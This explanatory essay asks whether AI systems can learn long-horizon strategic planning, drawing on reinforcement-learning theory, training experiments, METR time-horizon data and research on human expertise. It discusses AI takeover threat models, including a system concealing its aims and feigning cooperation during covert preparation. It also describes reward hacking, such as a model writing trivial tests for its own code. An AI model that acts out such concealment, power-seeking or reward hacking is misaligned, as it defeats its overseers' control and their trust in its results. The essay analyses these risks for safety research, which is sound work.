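# Can AI systems be trained in long-horizon strategic planning?

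## What is strategic competence, and why might it be slow to train?

Strategic competence is skill at choosing and revising plans to reach distant goals when other actors respond to those plans. Generals, company founders and party leaders have it to varying degrees. People who study the risks of advanced AI care about it because influential accounts of how AI systems could seize power describe something like a long campaign, in which a system conceals its aims, gathers resources, anticipates what governments will do and adapts when they surprise it. Some of these people expect AI systems to acquire this skill later than technical skills, because AI systems have improved fastest at tasks that a computer can grade, such as mathematics and programming, and nobody knows how to grade a strategy that way. If this expectation is right, there may be a period when AI systems do a great deal of technical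 work but are too poor at strategy to take over.

Suppose a coffee-machine maker that sells in one country must decide whether to enter the market next door, where an established rival holds most of the shelf space. The firm can enter now, wait, buy a small local company or stay out. The rival can cut prices, sign exclusive contracts with shops or lobby for a new safety standard, and its choice depends partly on what its managers expect the firm to do next. It may take five years to find out whether entering was profitable.

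If the firm enters the market, somebody has to negotiate a warehouse lease and set prices for the Christmas sale. These jobs require tactical skill, because the aim is given, the contest is local, and the result comes within days or weeks. Somebody can do them brilliantly even if the firm should never have entered.

Length alone doesn't make a task strategic either. Translating four hundred product manuals and moving the accounts to a foreign tax system could keep a team busy for a year, and a mistake in week two might spoil the work of month six. But the specification doesn't change, no opponent is working against the translators, and a reviewer can check each manual as soon as it is ready. For training, the important measure is the horizon, which is the time or number of dependent decisions between a choice and the result that shows whether it was good. Translating the manuals is a long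 project with mostly short horizons, whereas the decision to enter takes a single board vote and has a horizon of years.

Large language models (systems that learn from huge quantities of text to produce more of it) write business plans fluently, so it is easy to mistake their plausible strategic advice for strategic competence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers a model that completes a prompt promising an excellent business plan. He argues that generating the plan does not by itself make the model a planner, since it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions in pursuit of an objective.

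Advice can also read well but ignore the case in hand. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and other models to make choices across seven common business tensions. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly preferred differentiating a product to competing as a commodity, assisting workers to automating their jobs, and the long term to the short. Levina (2026) puts the number of simulations in the thousands and describes the picks as almost uniform. A coffee-machine maker with cheap factories and no brand may do best by competing on price, and an adviser who recommends differentiation to everyone will miss that. The simulated choices show that the models are insensitive to context, but they don't measure how much the bad advice would hurt a real firm. A single memo also doesn't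 test half of the skill, which is revising the plan, for example in month three after a rival has halved its prices.

### How training by reward works

A language model gets most of its early ability from predicting text. Developers then improve it on chosen tasks by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they are followed by a higher numerical reward. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state to the final reward.

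Say the task is to write a program that sorts delivery addresses. The model writes eight versions, and an automatic checker runs each against a set of tests, awarding 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Three pass, so the average reward is 0.375. In the simplest form of one common method, the training procedure gives each attempt an advantage

*A* = *r* − *m*

where *r* is that attempt's reward and *m* is the average of the group. The passing programs get +0.625 and the failing ones −0.375. The procedure then adjusts the model so that the choices in the passing programs become more probable and the choices in the failing programs less so, in proportion to *A*. Nobody tells the model which line of code was the good one. Over many thousands of problems, habits that help programs pass turn up more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and the accidents wash out.

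The checker in this example supplies a verifiable reward, a training score based on ground truth. Ground truth is an outcome or answer that settles whether a decision was good without relying on anyone's opinion, such as a win in chess or the correct solution to an equation.

Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, wrote in November 2025 that an environment must meet three conditions before a system can practise in it. It has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin, efficient, so that the system can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score any attempt. The address-sorting exercise easily meets all three. For the coffee machines, the training procedure needs eight entries into the same market from the same starting point, but the firm cannot return its rival and the shoppers to where they stood in January and try waiting instead.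 It gets one attempt in five years. Its profit at the end provides a score, but that score reflects the exchange rate and the price of coffee as well as the directors' judgement.

Karpathy thinks AI systems can improve at tasks that fail these conditions only through generalisation from other training or weaker means such as imitation, and he names strategic tasks among those that lag. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a conference talk, also contrasts fast gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in strategic decision-making, where verification is weak or delayed. Scale AI sells training data and environments, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Both sources describe a pattern across tasks, but neither controls for other factors to show that slow feedback is the cause.

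Rewarding a result that arrives sooner would speed up feedback, but the system may learn to improve that result at the expense of the long-term goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they start steering by it. A system rewarded for first-year sales may learn to sell coffee machines below cost, which works until the rival retaliates. If the reward is instead the marks that a panel of executives gives its written plans, the system may learn to impress executives rather than to plan well.

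The panel's score for a plan can be written as *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is the plan's real quality and *E* is everything else that affects the score, such as confident prose or a fashionable idea. Picking the highest-scoring plan out of a thousand therefore selects partly for high *E*. Training strengthens this effect by making high-scoring plans more common. If *E* is easier to raise than *Q*, much of the improvement in score will come from *E*. In the extreme case, which AI researchers call reward hacking, the system earns a high score without doing the job.

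### From Bostrom's superpowers to the problem of feedback

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists strategy as one of six "cognitive superpowers" that could matter to an AI system seeking to take control. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, paraphrase it as strategic planning, forecasting and analysis that improve the chances of achieving distant goals. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, uses Bostrom's term, "strategizing", and adds overcoming opposition to the definition. The other five superpowers are intelligence amplification, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

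Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. In the takeover scenario that the guide summarises, the system uses strategy mainly during a phase of covert preparation, when it draws up a robust long-term plan and pretends to be cooperative. The scenario includes little about how the system gets this skill, beyond the suggestion that once it has become good at improving itself, it may develop whichever superpowers it still lacks. It hardly covers the supply of training feedback.

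Carlsmith's report describes the dangerous kind of system as having three properties. It has *advanced capabilities* if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power today, such as business, military and political strategy, scientific research, engineering, hacking and persuasion. It does *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans that serve its objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if those models represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people with reasonable accuracy. His rough test of awareness is whether the system could describe what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from switching it off, about as well as a human could. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, plans in his sense but lacks strategic awareness because it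 models only the game.

Strategic competence is how well a system performs against opponents, whereas strategic awareness requires only human-level understanding. A director can know exactly what a price war does to both sides and still blunder into one. Similarly, an AI system could satisfy Carlsmith's definitions of planning and awareness while being a mediocre strategist. It could even have advanced capabilities, if it were superior at hacking or research rather than strategy.

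In February 2026, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, proposed that people deliberately work on making AI systems better strategists. He observed that high-level strategic competence shares some features with philosophical competence. In both, feedback from reality is sparse or absent, and training has to depend on human evaluations. Philosophy is surely the worse case, because no experiment can settle which moral theory is correct, whereas the coffee-machine firm eventually sees its bank balance. Wei Dai thought strategy might be significantly easier to train because people have a clearer idea of the goal, and because high-level strategy is continuous with low- and mid-level strategy, which is easier to teach.

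He has also suggested why the gap would open. Current training methods learn much less from each example than a human does, and compensate with enormous numbers of examples. That approach works in games, mathematics and coding, but it works badly where examples are few, as he thinks they are in philosophy and real-world long-horizon strategy. In June 2026, the research group Forethought interviewed him about topics including whether such a lag behind coding, mathematics and science is inevitable. The interviewers called the lag dangerous, though someone worried about AI takeover might welcome it.

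### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for expecting a delay runs as follows.

1. A takeover needs strategic competence beyond that of capable human groups.
2. AI systems must learn that competence from feedback.
3. Real feedback on strategy is slow, scarce and noisy.
4. No artificial environment supplies an adequate substitute.

Hence strategic competence lags behind the skills that developers can check, and the ability to take over lags with it.

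Premises 2 to 4 are the argument for the lag. Premise 1 explains why the lag matters for safety, and someone could reject it while agreeing that AI systems will be slow to learn strategy. The conclusion is also only comparative, so any delay from six months to thirty years would satisfy it.

Premise 1 sets its threshold at the strategic skill of capable human groups, such as a competent general staff or a well-run multinational, which is far below Bostrom's threshold. A credible route to takeover that needed no more strategic skill than these groups have would refute it. Carlsmith's list points to a possible one, since superiority at hacking or research might substitute for superior strategy. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat strategic competence as a separate condition from capability, autonomy, access and persistence when they analyse an AI system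 acting on its own. They also describe a process that involves no campaign, in which people gradually delegate authority until they have no realistic way to take it back.

Some familiar doubts about takeover are compatible with premise 1, which says only that superior strategy is necessary for a takeover. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. If he is right, superior strategy might not be *sufficient* for a takeover. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have doubted that AI systems would have much of an advantage in long-range planning.

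All machine learning uses feedback of some kind, so Premise 2 is a substantive claim only if it means feedback on strategic decisions themselves. It would be false if a system trained on text and checkable tasks, and on nothing strategic, could outplan strong human teams in contests with real stakes, which is Karpathy's generalisation route. It would also be false if a system could work out a good strategy when the decision arises, for example by testing plans on a predictive model of the market before a board votes. Bostrom also allowed that an AI system with a few narrow skills might use them to build others, in which case skill at AI research could substitute for experience of strategy.

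A real setting where strategic choices reach a clear result quickly and often would count against premise 3. For example, copies of the same system could each run one of ten thousand small online shops, with strategies assigned at random and accounts due in a month. If the skill they developed carried over to large firms with five-year plans, feedback would be neither slow nor scarce. An early sign that reliably predicted the five-year result would also count against the premise, provided it remained reliable after a system had trained on it, a condition that Goodhart's law makes hard to meet.

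An artificial environment is "adequate" in the sense of premise 4 if training there improves real strategic decisions, against opponents who respond, up to the level that premise 1 requires. A high score inside a game or a simulated market isn't enough to show this. The clearest refutation of the premise would be an experiment in which two copies of a system run comparable real firms, and the copy trained in simulated markets does much better than the one that wasn't. Scale AI reports that scoring criteria that adapt during training, by contrasting a model's outputs with one another, outperform fixed criteria written by humans and reduce reward hacking. That would count against premise 4 only if the gains also appeared in outcomes that weren't judged by any scoring criteria. The premise could also turn out to be partly wrong. If Wei Dai is right that high-level strategy is continuous with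 the lower levels, artificial environments might train the lower levels well and leave much less to learn at the top.

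## Why is feedback on long plans so scarce?

The coffee-machine firm gets one verdict in five years, while the model that sorts delivery addresses gets thousands in a day. Information theory offers a way to measure the gap. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then learning whether it succeeded conveys on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. A ten-minute task that a system passes half the time yields 1 bit per attempt, or 6 bits an hour. A one-year venture with a 5% chance of success yields about 0.29 bits a year, because failure was nearly certain and confirming it teaches little. In a year of continuous practice at the ten-minute task, a single copy of the system would receive some 180,000 times as much information as from the venture.

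*H*(*p*) limits only what a system can learn from the final yes/no verdict, not what it can learn from experience in general. A venture also produces monthly sales and customer complaints, and a system that learns to predict them may understand the market long before the verdict. But somebody still has to work out what those observations imply about the decision to enter.

### One reward for many decisions

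When the verdict does arrive, it covers thousands of decisions at once. A bad lease and a clever advertisement end up in the same profit figure. Credit assignment means working out which of many earlier decisions caused a later result, and the simplest reinforcement-learning methods do it crudely. For an episode with *T* decisions and a single final reward *R*, a basic policy-gradient method changes the model in the direction

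*g* = (*R* − *b*) × [∇ log *π*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) + … + ∇ log *π*(*a*_T | *s*_T)]

Here *π*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) is the probability the model assigned to its first action in the situation it faced, and ∇ log *π* is the adjustment to the model that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. The baseline *b* is a typical reward, such as the group average in the sorting example. The same number, *R* − *b*, multiplies every term, so if the venture did better than usual, every decision along the way, including the bad lease, becomes more likely.

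Over many episodes these errors cancel, but the number of episodes required depends on *T*. Suppose each decision is good (*x* = +1) or bad (*x* = −1) with equal probability, and the final reward is the sum of them all multiplied by a constant *c*. Apart from a constant factor, the estimate for the first decision is

*R* *x*₁ = *c* + *c* (*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + … + *x*₁*x*_T)

The first *c* is the right answer. The bracket is noise from the other *T* − 1 decisions, which averages to zero with a variance of *c*²(*T* − 1). With ten decisions the variance is 9*c*², and with a thousand it is 999*c*². Averaging over more episodes reduces the variance in proportion, so the thousand-decision venture needs 111 times as many episodes to estimate the effect of its first decision as precisely. The increase is smaller for a habit that recurs at every step, such as checking the stock before ordering, because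 one episode contains many trials of the habit but only one of the firm's decision whether to enter.

Feedback becomes much scarcer when one wrong step ruins the attempt. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in about 35% of attempts, but fifty steps in only 0.5%. In a group of eight attempts at the fifty-step task, all eight fail 96% of the time. Each attempt's reward then equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from them. *h1* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason over longer horizons, proves for a simplified version of this setting that training at full length with only a final reward requires exponentially more attempts per batch as the horizon grows.

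*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) shows the effect even on fairly short tasks. In its experiments, a small language model was trained on household chores in a text-based simulator using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with its group's average. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks whose shortest solution took at most four steps, and on 53.5% of those that took more than seven. Throughout training, 39% to 47% of attempts got part of the way but received the same reward as a complete failure.

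### Luck, missing comparisons and rivals who adapt

Suppose a new way of choosing markets raises the firm's success rate from 50% to 55%. Any investor would want that improvement, but how many ventures would it take to notice it? With the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change), the number of ventures needed under each method is about

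*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

and a slightly more exact formula gives 1,565. A thousand copies of a system could run both arms of this experiment on ten-minute tasks within an hour. The firm would have to enter 3,130 markets. A single result still carries almost a full bit when success is about as likely as failure, but if both methods seemed equally plausible beforehand, only about 0.002 bits concern which method is better.

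Reinforcement learning makes many small, noisy adjustments without needing a statistically significant result for each, but it still has to average out the same luck. Large differences take far fewer trials to detect. If the new method raised success to 80%, about 39 ventures per arm would be enough. Experience can therefore reveal large strategic errors long before it can distinguish a good strategy from a slightly better one.

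A firm that enters a market cannot go back and try waiting instead, so it has nothing to compare its result with. If it makes a profit, it may conclude that entering was right, even if waiting would have doubled the profit. Directors who always stay out when the incumbent looks strong get no evidence about whether that is the right choice.

All these calculations assume that the success rate stays constant while the evidence accumulates. But an incumbent that has watched two foreign firms undercut it may sign exclusive contracts before a third arrives, and the earlier episodes then no longer show how it behaves. If it changes its approach every two years and each episode takes five, no two episodes test a plan against the same approach. Games don't have this shortage because self-play can generate new opponents as fast as computers run, as it did for OpenAI Five, which learned the video game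 Dota 2.

### Getting feedback sooner

Reinforcement learning often shortens the horizon by discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives *k* steps later by *γ*^*k*, where *γ* is slightly less than 1. With daily steps and *γ* = 0.99, a reward one year away keeps about 2.6% of its weight, and a reward five years away keeps practically none. Discounting removes most of the noise from distant events, but it also leaves little reason to enter the market, because the profits are several years away.

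A value function is a learned estimate of the final reward to expect from the present situation, and training credits each decision with the change in that estimate. If a contract with a supermarket chain raises the firm's expected profit from two million to three million, training credits the decision to sign with one million on the day of signing. But systems usually learn the value function from completed episodes, and a system with only three finished ventures to learn from can only guess at both profit figures.

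Intermediate rewards can help a great deal when designers know which steps a task requires. The method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* rewards partial progress, and it raised the share of attempts the model could learn from from 23.7% to 82.0%. Its relative advantage over GRPO grew with task length, from 26.2% to 73.6%. Finding a mug is a safe milestone for putting a clean mug on a shelf because the task can't be done without it, but using first-year sales as a milestone for a market entry would run into the Goodhart problems already described.

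Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, reduce the noise another way. They group situations and actions with similar intentions, so that evidence about one action counts towards others like it, and show that the resulting estimate has bounded variance. The gain depends on similar-looking actions having similar consequences. This assumption can fail when, for example, two market entries look alike on paper but differ in the factor that decides their outcome.

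Developers can also start with short tasks and lengthen them as the model improves. *h1* proves that, within its simplified model, this approach avoids the exponential growth in training and works as well as rewarding every step. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents that work with text and images, initially set a limit of 75 turns from the start of training. Early attempts often contained long stretches of useless actions after the agent had lost track of the task, and performance on validation tasks declined with further training. To fix this, *Long-MDR* started with a lower limit and raised it to 75 turns. *KLong* (2026) similarly extends the time limit in stages, for tasks that exceed a model's normal limits on time and text.

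A curriculum needs short tasks whose lessons also hold for long ones. A five-week market entry is a poor model of a five-year one because the rival hasn't had time to respond.

### Judging the plan instead of the result

Process feedback avoids the wait for results by scoring a plan or its steps before the outcome is known. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, uses an experiment by Lightman and colleagues on mathematics problems as its reference result. A reward model trained on judgements of each reasoning step clearly outperformed one trained only on final answers, but it required 800,000 human labels. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to process feedback because a grader can check whether one line follows from the last, whereas experienced executives can disagree completely about whether to enter a market.

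Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a version of process feedback at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the present reward plus all expected future rewards. MONA favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must not look at what the action actually led to. All the foresight therefore comes from the approval score, and the five-year wait disappears. A panel could score a proposed market entry this afternoon and the developers could update the model tonight. The panel could also take its time, since Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from prediction markets or entire research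 projects.

MONA is a safety method meant to stop a system from learning schemes in which an early action corrupts a later evaluation. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with its reward depending partly on passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, judged by separate tests it had not written. The episodes with language models had only two steps, and the longer ones took place in a toy grid, so the results provide little evidence about whether approval can teach long-horizon planning.

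Approval also limits what the system can learn. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer scoring moves in advance would have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation and don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. They also note that the system still has an incentive to impress whoever gives the approval, which is again the problem of high *E* and ordinary *Q*.

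This limit may matter for premise 4 mainly in training systems to plan much better than their judges. A panel of excellent strategists might train a system to about their own level or slightly above it, since recognising a good plan is often easier than inventing one. That would bring the system close to the threshold in premise 1. Training it well beyond that threshold would require either judges who can recognise strategies better than any they have seen, or feedback from the actual outcomes of plans.

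### How far ahead must a learner look?

Despite the obstacles described so far, a task's length is often a poor measure of its difficulty. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) explain why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. If a game offers *A* actions at each of *T* steps, there are *A*^*T* possible sequences, and in the worst case a learner must try nearly all of them. Yet ordinary algorithms solve many games that have far too many sequences to try.

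Their explanation uses a very simple learner. At each step it tries every sequence of the next *k* actions, finishes the episode *m* times at random after each sequence, and averages the final rewards. It then takes the first action of the best sequence. The total cost is *T*²*A*^*H* steps of play, where

*H* = *k* + log_*A* *m*

and the effective horizon is the smallest *H* that gives at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It combines how far the learner must search exhaustively with how many random continuations it needs to see the difference between actions.

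The effective horizon is about as long as the game if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, but it hardly depends on the game's length if every correct action earns a point, even if all the points arrive at the end. So delay alone doesn't necessarily make learning exponentially hard. In the first 50 steps of Freeway, an old Atari game about crossing a road, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Two standard algorithms solve this part of the game in under 1.5 million steps of play, while the worst-case formula predicts about 10²⁵. Across 155 game environments, the effective horizon predicted how much training one standard algorithm needed better than the worst-case formula did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.24.

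For the coffee-machine firm, the value of entering depends on who manages the business afterward. Suppose entering earns five million with competent management and loses eight million with random management, while staying out earns nothing. A learner that judges the first move by random continuations will learn to stay out. To find that entering can be better, it would have to search through a long run of good later decisions, so its effective horizon is long. A learner that already manages well can find this by looking one step ahead.

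The theory also applies when a pre-trained policy replaces random play, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon predicted when starting from such a policy would speed up training. This somewhat supports Wei Dai's suggestion that lower-level strategy leads into high-level strategy, since good tactics make the consequences of strategic choices easier to see.

However, all 155 environments are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same result. No rival learns between episodes, and the learner can start again at any time. The effective horizon weakens the argument that long tasks must be hard to learn, but it doesn't increase the number of market entries a system can learn from.

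### Experiments that change the length

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by building tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution required. Increasing length alone severely destabilised training, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding successes and of assigning credit. This is compatible with the effective horizon, because their longer tasks require more correct decisions rather than just delaying the reward.

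*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports two ways of shortening tasks that stabilised training on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. One let the model use actions that bundle several steps, and the other divided the goal into subgoals. Models trained on the shortened tasks could often handle longer versions. If this also held for strategic planning, the shortage of long training episodes would matter much less.

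Even in simple procedures, skill at short tasks doesn't always carry over to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned four-step workflows from worked examples. It completed every four-step task, a quarter of the eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step tasks. The longer workflows also gave the model more to keep track of, so length may not be the whole explanation.

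*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) trained systems to reach goals drawn from recorded behaviour and varied how distant those goals were. Training on more distant goals made the systems worse even at reaching nearby ones, but distance alone couldn't explain the pattern. The paper's hypothesis is that the effect depends on how much an action reveals about the goal it serves. The firm's position after five years reveals little about any one decision, so if the hypothesis is right, strategy is hard to train for reasons beyond the long wait for results.

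The most detailed evidence comes from *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), in which Men, Jin and colleagues trained language models from scratch on an artificial world of recipes, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. A model had to make a target item by combining ingredients in the right order, with useless items mixed in. Short tasks took one to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. The main measure was whether at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

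A model trained only on short tasks solved 93.12% of short tasks, 0.83% of middle-length tasks and no long ones, although the longer tasks were built from the same kinds of steps. Adding 5% of the available middle-length examples to its training raised middle-length success to 51.88%. Adding 5% of the long examples raised long-task success to only 11.46%, and it took half of them to reach 78.54%. A few examples of how steps fit together can therefore help a lot, but the number needed rose quickly with task length, and any business plan would be longer than these tasks.

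The quality of the examples mattered too. When suboptimal ways of working outnumbered optimal ones by eight to four in the training data, success on middle and long tasks fell to nearly zero. Men and colleagues then tried to repair this model with reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the only feedback was a final pass or fail. Its average success rate per attempt, across all three lengths, fell from 15.19% to 13.61%, and it still solved no long tasks. The same training raised the success rate of a model whose data had an even mix of optimal and suboptimal patterns from 26.13% to 38.47%. The final reward helped only the model that already succeeded occasionally on long tasks.

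Step-by-step feedback worked better when Men and colleagues had an expert model score each small piece of the badly trained model's own attempts, which raised that model's average to 33.78%. But this method requires an expert that has already mastered the task. Developers can build one for an artificial world of recipes, but nobody has one for entering foreign markets.

All these experiments have fixed rules and no opponents, so they test only the problem of many decisions. Shortening a task doesn't remove the other obstacles. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), language models run a simulated company, and every tested model still ended with less cash than it started with when the simulation was cut from 500 days to 50.

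### What growth in METR's time horizons shows

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has nevertheless grown very fast. The number of steps is a poor measure of a task's length because many steps are inconsequential. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the system, and one of those sent a message to the wrong person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a task takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

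*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the pace of later progress is hard to measure.

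METR's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long it takes to get feedback on them. A software task that takes a person two working days may have tests that grade the finished program in seconds, and developers can reset it and try again many times. The tasks contain many dependent decisions, but they mostly don't involve scarce episodes, luck, missing comparisons or rivals who adapt. The growth in the time horizon is therefore good evidence that AI systems can improve at tasks with long chains of decisions when somebody can check the result. It is much weaker evidence that they can overcome the other obstacles, which distinguish entering a market from writing a large program.

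Greater reliability could also explain much of the growth without any improvement in planning. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that larger models could execute deliberately simple tasks for many more turns. It describes such gains as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which involve many more possible actions and sources of error.

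Still, training on long tasks with checkable results may teach an AI system more than endurance. A system that spends months proving a hard theorem has to decide which intermediate results are worth pursuing, and nobody needs to grade those decisions separately. It might learn skills that a strategist needs, such as choosing subgoals, abandoning a failing approach and gathering information before committing itself. Such training is hard to start, because the system learns nothing from a final reward until some attempts succeed. Developers might overcome this with a curriculum of steadily harder problems, but proving theorems would still not give the system practice against an opponent who adapts.

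## How do people become good strategists when feedback is poor?

A general may fight one war in a career, and a founder may start three companies. Armies and investors still pay a great deal for people they regard as good at strategy. If those people learned the skill from so few episodes, AI systems might not need millions of episodes either. But it is hard to tell how much they learned, because poor feedback makes strategic skill hard to measure as well as hard to learn.

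### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. The education blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) relays his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. A meteorologist knows a lot about how weather systems develop, has current data, and can see the next day whether she was right.

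*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells Hogarth's example of a wicked environment. An early-twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients he suspected, which made his hunches seem correct. A coffee-machine firm could fool itself in the same way if it decided a market was hopeless, sent its weakest manager there on a tiny budget, and took the failure as confirmation.

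*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes kind from wicked environments by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where the person applies the lesson. As Brooker explains in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), an environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches closely. It is wicked if one setting contains only part of what is in the other, if the two overlap only partly, or if they have nothing in common. A director who has seen only the markets that her firm chose to enter has learned from only some of the cases she must judge. If a rival has since changed its management, what she learned about it overlaps only partly with what she now faces.

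By this definition, feedback can be fast and plentiful and still be wicked. A simulated market can return a result in a second, but an AI system that practises there will learn the wrong lesson if real rivals lobby for a new safety standard and the simulated ones never do. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, adds that attackers in computer security try very hard to make the environment wicked. Business rivals can do this too, by hiding their costs or feigning weakness, whereas chess players can set traps but can't falsify the result of the game.

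### When is an expert's intuition trustworthy?

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein studied professionals who decide well under pressure. They set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. In their account, intuition is recognition, in which a situation calls up a pattern stored in memory. They argue that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. First, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what will happen next or what an action will achieve. Second, the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

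Chess meets both conditions. Masters need about a decade of serious play, during which they learn to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Firefighting comes close, because a burning building probably shows early signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires and imagined many more. Klein's research found that commanders usually generate a single plan, run through it in their minds, and modify or replace it only if they find a fault. But an experienced commander may misjudge a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, because they have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

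Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker as an environment that is highly valid but also very uncertain, because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success without guaranteeing it. Generals can therefore learn from experience, but most see few campaigns, while a poker player sees thousands of hands. If sound intuition requires both a valid environment and enough practice, a general can develop it for problems that recur in every exercise, such as moving supplies, but has little chance to develop it for deciding whether to open a second front.

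A chief executive probably has what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, or real skill at some parts of a job and little at others. Their example is a financial analyst who can judge whether a firm will do well commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. The coffee-machine firm's chief executive gets regular feedback on hiring, pricing and contracts, but hardly any on which markets to enter. Kahneman suspects that success at short-term tasks makes professionals overconfident in their long-term judgements, and he and Klein both warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

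A review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The second group's work is closer to strategy. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

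These conditions apply to quick, intuitive judgements. A board that spends three months analysing a market can go beyond what its members recognise at a glance, but it still has to make assumptions about how a rival will react, and it has few earlier cases to check them against.

### Does experience make people better strategists?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events against what later happened. Kahneman and Klein report that, fifteen years after he began, it was clear that these highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting political events. Kahneman and Klein infer that the task itself is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin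 and Mao had been female.

Their inference goes further than the comparison supports. Experts and newspaper readers could forecast equally well because nobody can foresee the events, or because both groups overlook the same clues. Newspaper readers have also already absorbed a good deal of expert opinion. And forecasting world events is only part of strategy. A firm that can't predict the price of coffee in five years can still learn to sign cancellable leases. Tetlock's result is strong evidence that years of experience don't reliably teach long-range political forecasting, but weaker evidence about whether they teach people to choose good plans.

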